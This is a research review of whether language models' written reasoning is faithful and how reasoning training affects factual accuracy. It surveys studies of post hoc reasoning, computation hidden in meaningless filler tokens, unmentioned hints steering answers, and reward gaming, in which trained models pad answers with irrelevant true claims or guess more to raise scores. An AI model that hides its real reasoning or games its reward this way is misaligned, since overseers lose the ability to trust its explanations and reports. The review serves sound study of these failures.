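The model relied on its reasoning much more for algebra than for the tests of knowledge. Removing the whole chain changed over 60% of its algebra answers but fewer than 10% of its answers about school science. Most of the reasoning about school science seems to be what Lanham and colleagues call post hoc, meaning that the model writes it when its conclusion is already settled.

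A model can also rely on its written reasoning without benefiting much from it. In the logic test, the chain of thought changed many answers but raised accuracy by only 1 point, so it must have turned nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed and corrected it while writing the rest of the chain. Also, only about 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible.

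Another test checked whether the wording of the chains carried hidden information that was useful to the model. A second model, which couldn't see the question, reworded the beginning of each chain, and the first model continued from there. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably didn't matter.

Lanham and colleagues measured how often reasoning changed a model's answer, to see how reliance on reasoning varies with model size. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed fewer answers for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models also relied less on their written steps when adding 2 to 16 numbers, and all the models relied less on them when the sums were easier. The researchers suggest that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to use a model less capable than the best available. If this carries over to factual questions,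 the reasoning matters most when the model is unsure of the fact, which is also when the reasoning is most likely to contain mistakes.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. Their tests can rule out some kinds of unfaithful reasoning but can't establish that a chain of thought is faithful.

### Dots in place of reasoning

The filler test replaced each chain with a row of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy didn't improve on any of the eight benchmarks, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA. Wei and colleagues had also found no effect from dots in 2022, and dots didn't help Allen-Zhu and Li's models with invented biographies. In 2023 it therefore looked as if any gain from written reasoning came entirely from its content.

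Two papers then showed that models can learn to use filler text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models with 34 million weights to say whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 15, 72 and 23 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With lists of 12 numbers, the models were right 66% of the time when they answered at once, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time when they first produced dots.

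The models learned to benefit from dots only when half of their training examples had dots and the other half had written reasoning whose steps don't depend on one another, so that a model could do them all at once. Training on dots alone brought no benefit, and neither did training on reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as they usually do in text that people write.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, used a "pause" token that carries no meaning. They trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text with pauses scattered through it, then trained it further on each task with 10 or 50 pauses after the question. It did better than a model trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points on the reading test SQuAD, and the model also improved on Natural Questions and another test of fact recall. Adding pauses only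 in the second stage of training gave mixed results, and adding dots to a model with no such training didn't help.

Goyal and colleagues also explain why pauses can't do everything that written reasoning can. A model with $L$ layers that writes $M$ tokens of reasoning can perform roughly $M \times L$ operations in sequence. A pause is the same whatever the model has worked out, so unlike a written step, it carries no results back to the first layer. Pauses let the model perform more operations in parallel, but the longest sequence of operations is still about $L$. By this account, pauses could help a model gather several facts at once but would be of little use for tracking a long series of cup swaps. Later work, such as *Thinking Without Words* (2026), trains models to reason in abstract tokens that people can't read.

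Some recent large models benefit from filler without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when at least 100 dots, numbers or letters came between the question and the answer. On questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose from 21% to 24%, and that of Kimi K2, another open model, rose from 27% to 36%. When DeepSeek V3 got such a sum wrong, the researchers could usually still find both numbers in its internal activity, but not their total. Filler may therefore have helped the model more with combining facts than with recalling them.

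Extra computation may not explain all of these gains. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in computer code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 points, but the effect depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when the researchers stopped the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. The model can't have used those tokens to work on the problem, so something else about the longer input must have helped.

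*Think Fast* (2026) reports that filler had practically no effect on average across a range of tests, though repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models a little. Filler clearly helps on some tasks, but there's little sign of a general benefit.

### What a hundred attempts can find

Brauer's and Baherwani's teams used only questions that require a model to work something out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of edit to questions that mostly need one stored fact. They used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which ask who makes a product, which label a musician records for, who wrote a work, or whom someone married. They chose these four relations partly because the answers are hard to guess.

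They began with the unedited comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B answered every question 100 times with reasoning on and 100 times with it off. From these answers, Gekhman and colleagues computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of the $n$ answers to a question are right, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

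which they average over all questions. Suppose a model gets a question right in 2 of its 100 attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, its pass@10 is about 19%, and its pass@50 is about 75%.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap often widened as $k$ grew, and for Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA Verified the score nearly doubled at some values of $k$. If reasoning only made the model choose more reliably among answers it already gave fairly often, the gap should shrink as $k$ grows, because enough attempts without reasoning would find those answers too. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings up answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. That conclusion is fair if "effectively unreachable" means very rare. An answer with a 1% chance on each attempt will appear at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time, so most of the answers that never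 appeared probably had less than a 1% chance per attempt.

Someone who asks a question once benefits only from pass@1, unless something can pick out the right answer from a hundred samples. A high pass@100 can also come from varied guesses, which are more likely to succeed on SimpleQA Verified, where many questions ask for dates, than on the relations from EntityQuestions. Calderon and colleagues' results on consistency suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Pass@k also scores a false answer the same as "I don't know", so these curves can't show whether reasoning led to more false statements.

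For an overall measure, Gekhman and colleagues average the relative gain over all values of $k$ up to 100, and give each value a weight equal to $k$:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

More than half the weight falls on values of $k$ above 70, so $\Omega$ mostly describes what a large number of attempts can find. Because $\Omega$ measures relative gains, a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. This may partly explain why the weakest model, Qwen3 32B, appears to benefit most.

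They used $\Omega$ to test whether reasoning helps because it breaks questions into parts. Of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, 97 are labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. The gain on these was no larger than on the rest, as far as such a small group can show, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it may have been zero. But Zhao and colleagues found larger gains on the multi-hop questions in FRAMES, which are considerably harder to put together. Reasoning can evidently help by breaking questions into parts, but the gain on single-hop questions needs another explanation.

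### Repeating "Let me think."

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether extra computation could be that explanation by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. With this filler, 26.2% of single answers were correct on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions, the share was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%.

The model might simply work better in reasoning mode, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. A control run with "Let me think." written only once tested this. The model did consistently worse than with the repeated version, although both were in reasoning mode and neither contained any information, so the length of the text made a difference. Some of the gain may still have come from a side effect of longer input, as in Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test.

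One question in the paper asks in what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it correctly answered 2018, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 when given the repeated sentence, but it answered incorrectly when given the single sentence. The example is a useful illustration, but it is poor evidence because a model that gives two neighbouring years similar probabilities could produce the same pattern by chance.

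On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler raised $\Omega$ until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, but $\Omega$ then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Filler of any length also gave lower pass@k curves than the model's real reasoning, so Gekhman and colleagues looked for a second explanation in the content of the reasoning.

For single answers, though, the content of the reasoning can explain less of the gain. With its own reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. The comparison is rough because these figures leave out a few questions, but it suggests that the repeated sentence gave about three quarters of the benefit on SimpleQA Verified and more on EntityQuestions. The content seems to matter most for correct answers the model rarely produces.

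### Related facts as cues

The model's reasoning on these questions rarely contained an argument. Mostly it listed possible answers, recalled related facts or described a search. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts act as cues, much as thinking of one thing makes people quicker to remember things connected with it. They call this factual priming. To test it, they reduced each piece of reasoning to a list of facts, using other runs of Gemini models:

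1. One run extracted every complete factual statement and left out plans, guesses about what the question means, and bare names.
2. A second run removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. A third removed any statement that gave away the answer. It did this once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had actually given.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered again, either with the list of facts in place of its reasoning or with reasoning off and the list in the prompt. For comparison, it also answered with meaningless text of about the same length. In both set-ups, it did much better with the facts than with the meaningless text. When the list replaced the reasoning, the model recovered most of the gain in pass@k, and on EntityQuestions it did as well as with its full reasoning, which was far longer.

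The third step leaves in statements that mention the answer without linking it to the question. If the question is who wrote a novel, for example, a statement that the right author wrote another novel could stay. The list might then help because the answer is one of a few names in it. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every statement containing the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than meaningless text. So the benefit probably comes partly from seeing the answer's name and partly from facts that don't include it.

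The main example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and kept the other nine. Given these nine with reasoning off, the model again answered Birendra. Given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

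Gekhman and Herzig (2026) describe the earlier kings as "stepping stones" in their summary of the work, which is also called *Thinking to recall*. But a list of the first nine kings nearly gives the answer away, because the model then only has to recall who came after King Mahendra. Few people could name a country's tenth king without counting, just as Sun and colleagues' student had to recite pi. This example therefore fits the older idea that reasoning helps a model work through steps. The averages over 2,000 questions are better evidence for priming, since few of those questions involve a sequence. A test of how the model does with true facts about the same subject, chosen by someone else, would be more convincing still.

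### False facts in the reasoning

If facts in the reasoning act as cues, false ones could presumably mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues used a Gemini model with web search to check each fact separately in all 100 reasoning traces for every question. They reread 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. They set aside traces that had no facts or had facts the checker couldn't classify as true or false, and called the remaining traces "clean" if every fact was true.

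| Traces followed by a right answer (%) | All facts true | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

These gaps mix easy questions with hard ones, which can make them look large even when false facts make no difference. For example, a model might write 90 clean traces and 10 with a false fact about a famous author, and answer correctly 80% of the time either way. For an obscure author, it might write 10 clean traces and 90 with a false fact, and answer correctly 10% of the time either way. Across both authors, the answer would be right after 73% of the clean traces and 17% of the others.

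The checker's instructions probably added to the problem. The checker had to call a fact incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so it may have marked some true facts about obscure subjects as false. The model also gets more questions about obscure subjects wrong.

To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces that contained a false fact with clean traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those that the model always or never got right. They then plotted each question's success rate after traces with a false fact against its rate after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If such a line starts near zero, a model that gets a question right after 50%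 of clean traces gets it right after 42% or 43% of traces with a false fact. That drop is far smaller than the one from 71.1% to 32.2%, so most of the difference on EntityQuestions comes from how hard the questions are.

Even the smaller effect may be an overestimate. A success rate based on ten traces is imprecise, and random error in the clean rates flattens a fitted line, so the slope would be a little below 1 even if false facts were harmless. A false fact and a wrong answer may also have a common cause. If the model confuses two people with the same name early in its reasoning, it will get both the details and the answer wrong, and correcting one of the details might not change the answer.

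Lanham and colleagues' method could settle whether a model's answer depends on the facts in its written reasoning. An experimenter would take reasoning with no errors, make one fact false and measure how often the answer changes. In their own experiments, an inserted mistake sometimes changed the answer, but the effect was smallest on school science questions, which the model could usually answer correctly without written reasoning.

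### Choosing traces with true facts

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated the effect of keeping only the better traces. For each question, they calculated how often Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer was right among all its traces, among those that contained facts, and among those whose facts were all true.

| Right answers (%) | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9 | 56.9 |
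| Traces that contain facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Traces whose facts are all true | 31.3 | 59.8 |

These figures compare traces for the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect them. Choosing traces that contain any factual claims, true or false, accounts for more than half of the improvement on both sets. Requiring the claims to be true adds only about 1 point.

This makes little sense as a practical method, because the checker has web search and could look up the answer itself. Gekhman and colleagues present it as an estimate of what training might achieve if it rewarded models for writing true facts before answering. The estimate doesn't include declining to answer, so it doesn't show whether such a model would make fewer false statements or just more correct ones.

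### Reasoning that helps without explaining

Lanham and colleagues' cutting test treats an answer that changes when the reasoning is removed as a sign that the model depended on that reasoning. The answer about Pennington's induction year meets this criterion, since the model gave 2019 without reasoning and 2018 with it. But the reasoning contains no support for 2018. The model may have needed the reasoning only for its length, and reading it would not show where the date came from.

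Priming makes this harder to notice because the text looks more like an explanation. A model might write three true facts about a musician and then name the right record label. The facts may have made the name easier to recall, but they don't imply it, so checking that they are true doesn't show whether the label is right. Such reasoning is at best partly faithful, because it lists cues but omits most of how the model got from them to the answer.

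Dots are the extreme case, since they have no meaning but the answer can still depend on the model's internal activity at them. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied DeepSeek V3's internal activity at 100 dots from one question to the other. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the other question, although its prompt was unchanged.

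## Training models to reason, and its effect on facts

Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. They mostly use maths and programming problems, because a program can easily check the answers. These scores don't depend on whether the model gives a person's correct birthplace or responds "I don't know" instead of guessing. Factual answers could therefore get worse while maths improves, and several groups reported in 2025 that this had happened.

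### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with six ordinary ones of the same size or family. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and a part of HaluEval in which the model must pick the correct answer from two. The reasoning models did worse. The table shows three of the pairs, along with GPT-4o and o1, which Li and Ng tested separately.

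| Truthful or correct answers (%), ordinary → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Distill Llama 8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

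The largest drops are hard to believe. Random guessing would score 50% on HaluEval, so a model that scores 11.6% is probably failing to give answers that the scoring program can read. Four of the six reasoning models were also trained only to imitate R1's written reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of their own. The drop from V3 to R1 is better evidence that training a model to reason can make it less truthful, but o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so this doesn't always happen.

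Long answers show a similar decline. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) scored answers to six sets of open-ended requests, such as writing a biography. They used VeriScore, a program that splits a response into separate claims and searches the web for support for each. Precision, the share of claims with support, was 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% for R1. It was 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 38.3% for QwQ, a reasoning model of the same size. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims than Qwen 2.5's (27.3 on average, compared with 21.9), but R1's contained fewer than V3's. When GPT-4o compared the answers for quality, it preferred QwQ's to Qwen 2.5's 68% of the time, so people who judge answers by general impression may not notice the extra errors.

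Developers have also reported mixed results. OpenAI (2025) published figures for o3 and o4-mini in a system card, the document that describes a new model's safety tests. One test, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. The earlier model o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong, while o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong. If these figures are shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of them and got 25% of its attempts wrong, while o3 attempted 92% and got 36% of its attempts wrong. Answering more questions therefore doesn't fully explain o3's additional errors. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 got 44% wrong and o3 got 51% wrong. OpenAI wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and that the cause needed more research.

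All three models in that card are reasoning models, so the figures can't show how reasoning compares with answering directly. Comparing R1 with V3 doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning either, because their weights differ. Suppose an ordinary model gets 50% of questions right, and the reasoning model that replaces it gets 45% right with reasoning and 35% with reasoning switched off. The training lowered accuracy by 15 points and the written reasoning recovered 10 of them, but someone who saw only the 50% and the 45% would blame the reasoning.

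More recent figures suggest that the problem isn't built into reasoning models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall in fields such as law and health, and scores models by their right answers minus their wrong ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, both at high reasoning settings. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which the test defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. These figures imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and about 22% wrong. Both give far more right answers than wrong ones, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher mostly because it guesses less readily. These results don't show how either model would do with its reasoning off.

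### Rewards that check only the final answer

Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. In the next largest group, the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it. Li and Ng didn't examine the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so their count doesn't show that reasoning caused R1's errors.

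They blame training that gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and offer three theoretical arguments. The first concerns noise. Let $p$ be the chance that a response is right and $v$ the change to the weights that a right response would produce. A wrong response produces no change, so the average change is $pv$ and its variance is $p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2$. The ratio of the typical fluctuation to the average is then

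$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\lVert v\rVert}{p\,\lVert v\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right 1% of the time. On hard questions, the model usually learns nothing and occasionally makes a large jump. (Li and Ng state that the variance itself is extremely high when $p$ is small. It actually shrinks, but the average shrinks faster.)

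Their other two arguments concern exploration. The model has to keep its responses varied to find rare right answers, which also produces more false ones. If it puts all its probability on one wrong answer, it never produces a right one, so training can't correct it.

These arguments explain why training may fail to teach a model the right answers to hard questions, but not really why the model would give more wrong answers than before. They also apply equally to maths, where the same training works very well. A more convincing explanation is that ordinary training gives every token in a response the same credit. If a model writes two false sentences about a person and then happens to give the right birthplace, training makes the false sentences more probable along with the answer. The reward also encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued that tests do.

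Li and Ng's remedy is to check each sentence of the reasoning. Their training questions come with passages from Wikipedia, and a checking model gives a sentence 1 point if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for a response is its answer score plus the average score of its sentences. Training would normally make every sentence more probable in a response that beats the average for its question, but this method makes sentences that the passages contradict less probable. It also makes supported sentences more probable even when the response as a whole scores below average.

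Li and Ng trained on 2,000 multi-hop questions and about 8,000 maths problems. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. On the same tests, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 26.4% to 41.1%, from 12.2% to 42.0% and from 36.7% to 67.1%. Both models also improved greatly at maths, so a reward for facts doesn't have to weaken reasoning. The HaluEval gains partly reflect better formatting, since both models started below the 50% expected from guessing. But when Li and Ng trained the Qwen model on the same questions with a reward for the final answer only, it scored lower on HaluEval throughout training. Checking the sentences therefore seems to help, at least for models of this size.

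### Training on trivia questions

If the problem is that models learn to reason about maths, developers could instead train them to reason about what they remember. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, after measuring how much reasoning helps existing models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

They used two measures, exact match and extracted recall. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is the same as a reference answer, apart from trivial differences in form. For extracted recall, GPT-5-mini extracts the answer stated most confidently in the response, and the response counts as right if the extract contains a reference answer. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" fails exact match when the reference is "Leonardo da Vinci", but passes extracted recall. Extracting a single answer also prevents a model from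 scoring by listing several guesses.

Ma and Hewitt turned reasoning off in three open models by forcing them to leave the space for reasoning empty, which lowered extracted recall by 6.9 points on average. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 45.2% to 60.1%, and that of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 41.4% to 55.1%. A distilled DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion weights gained less than 1 point on either test, presumably because it had few stored facts to recall. These results agree with Calderon and colleagues' finding that models trained mainly on maths and code still recall facts better when they reason. The true gap may be larger, because Olmo solved 71.6% of competition maths problems with its reasoning empty and so probably wrote its working in the answer.

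Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised extracted recall by a further 0.8 points on average across these three models and GPT-5.2. The increase was statistically significant in four of the eight comparisons. The phrase didn't help the three open models on maths, and Ma and Hewitt conclude that by default the models reason as well as they can about maths but not about facts. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit that contrast, because it gained 1.2 points on maths, about as much as on either factual test.

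They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. An exact answer earned 1 point, a response containing the answer among other words earned half a point, and a badly formatted response lost a tenth of a point. The reward did not depend on the reasoning. For comparison, they also trained a copy to imitate the original model's reasoning when it had led to a right answer.

| Extracted recall of gpt-oss-20b (%) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
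|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| After imitating its own successful reasoning | 63.8 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 | 4.1 |

Exact match rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6% on TriviaQA and from 6.0% to 18.2% on Natural Questions. Most of this difference comes from shorter answers, which the reward favoured. The 9.9-point gain in extracted recall on TriviaQA is a better estimate of the improvement in recall. The gains on the other tests show that the model learned more than how to answer TriviaQA questions, but the gain on SimpleQA was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Training can help a model use the facts it has stored, but a model of this size has probably stored few of the facts needed for SimpleQA.

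It isn't clear that the model learned to reason better. Its reasoning grew only slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens on average on TriviaQA, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement when they read it. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model suggested Rabindranath Tagore, then settled on an "Abdul Hamid" and kept repeating that name. The trained model's reasoning consisted only of the words "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." But on a question about the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model considered Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly choosing Mexico.

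In many of the cases that only the trained model got right, it reached the right answer sooner. Training may have made the facts easier to recall directly, with the reasoning contributing no more than before. Running the trained model with its reasoning left empty would help settle this, but Ma and Hewitt didn't do so. They did train another copy to answer with just a stock phrase in place of reasoning, and it got only about 26% of TriviaQA right. The original model got 45.2% without reasoning, so this training probably went wrong, and the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning is necessary.

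Neither measure separates wrong answers from abstentions, and the reward gave nothing for declining. The trained model may therefore have learned to guess on questions it would have declined before. Other rewards do give credit for declining. KnowRL, which also checks facts in the reasoning, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, before adding points for facts and formatting. Guessing then scores higher on average than declining only if the chance of being right is more than two in three. A small model rarely reaches that level on hard questions, so it can score best by declining nearly everything.

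Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found this problem when they tried to reproduce KnowRL. Their runs collapsed into refusals if they used the published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of training on examples. KnowRL's released version also declines most SimpleQA questions. Its published score counts only the questions it answers, so declining more can raise the score without more right answers. Wang and colleagues' mixed-mode training has the opposite bias because it punishes declining.

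### Rewards for long answers

A biography can't be marked just right or wrong, and a reward for precision alone can teach a model to write less. A biography with one true claim has a precision of 100%, while one with 45 true claims and 5 false ones has 90%. A reward that also counts true claims can teach a model to add irrelevant ones. Early in their work, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

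They designed a reward with three parts to prevent both kinds of evasion. If VeriScore finds $F$ supported claims among $T$ claims in an answer, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

where $J$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ determine how much detail and relevance count, and a badly formatted response gets −1. The reward scores only the answer, so the model can write anything in its reasoning. To make this practical, Chen and colleagues cut the time needed to check an answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds.

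They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate examples of reasoning about factual requests, and then trained it with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over the six sets of requests. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original (%) |
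|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Surprisingly, the reward for precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed. They contained fewer claims in total, but more supported ones. Amatya and colleagues note that, at the same precision, the 1 in the denominator gives answers with more claims a higher reward, which may be part of the reason. For example, one true claim scores 1/2 and ten true claims score 10/11. The model with the highest precision also had the least popular answers, because it padded them with general facts that had little to do with the request.

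Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model. The version with the highest weight on detail made about 15 more supported claims per answer than the main model, and 6 more unsupported ones. About 71% of the extra claims were supported, which is no worse than the rest, so the main drawback of asking for more detail was lower relevance. Training instead on fixed pairs of better and worse answers gave almost the same precision (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

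The 23-point gain in precision is large, but reasoning may not be the cause, because the trained model had new weights as well as reasoning, while the original model answered directly. Training a model to answer directly with the same reward would show how much the reasoning contributes. Chen and colleagues also used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with different models inside it, and didn't have people check the results.

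Amatya and colleagues have since tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including this one. Their first run used about a tenth of the original training, adjusted only a small set of added weights and left out the relevance part of the reward. In their reproduction of the original tests, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. A short version of the training therefore isn't enough, but this doesn't refute the published result. On a common set of tests, none of the five methods improved substantially on untrained Llama 3.1 8B.

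For these common tests, Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the relevance part included. The resulting model answered many more short questions, mostly wrongly. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the share it declined fell from 81.2% to 41.4%, while right answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2% and wrong answers, by subtraction, rose from about 15% to 53%. Most of the change probably came from the stage of imitating examples, because the reinforcement learning that followed changed accuracy on short questions by less than 1 point in every method. A model trained to write factual biographies may thus answer short questions that it should decline.

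High precision can be misleading. The model trained with FAITH, another of the five methods, had the highest precision of all on biographies, but its answers were often a single word and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. Among models that wrote at length, about two fifths of the biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the request. VeriScore also makes mistakes, mainly by rejecting true claims. In a sample of claims on which two human checkers agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, so these scores overstate how much models make up.

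Other attempts to balance precision and detail have had limited success. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models reduced their errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. In the same paper, rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's hardly increased the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly did increase it, but made the answers somewhat less accurate. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead penalises excessive length and uses a checklist of facts to assess the content.

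A different approach lets the model include doubtful claims in its reasoning but keep them out of its answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning and marked it as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to use only the reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The researchers trained models on these examples to mark their own steps and answer accordingly, so the finished model needs no search.

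Across five sets of long-answer tests, marking the steps raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 65.6 to 69.1 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to 71.8. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained the models with a reward based on VeriScore, which raised Llama's score to 68.0 but left Qwen3's at 65.2. The large gain that Chen and colleagues got with Llama may therefore not carry over to models that already have reasoning training. Marking the steps worked better for both models, probably because they can often identify which of their own claims are doubtful. It can't remove a false claim to which the model assigns high confidence.

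## Tests of what the written reasoning leaves out

Luo, Peng and colleagues could train models to mark doubtful steps only because those steps were written down. If something outside the text affected the answer, a reader who checks every sentence will miss it. To look for such influences, researchers change something in the question that shouldn't matter. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the change. This tests whether the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. Editing the reasoning is a different test, which checks whether the answer depends on the text.

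### Hints in the question

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put multiple-choice examples in the prompt and reordered the options so that the right answer was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked "A" on new questions where it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the reasoning never mentioned the pattern but gave arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

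In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. One kind attributes an answer to a professor, for example, while others put the answer in mock data about the question or in the code of a supposed grading program. If a hint changes a model's answer on $n$ questions, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint on $m$ of them, the disclosure rate is $m/n$.

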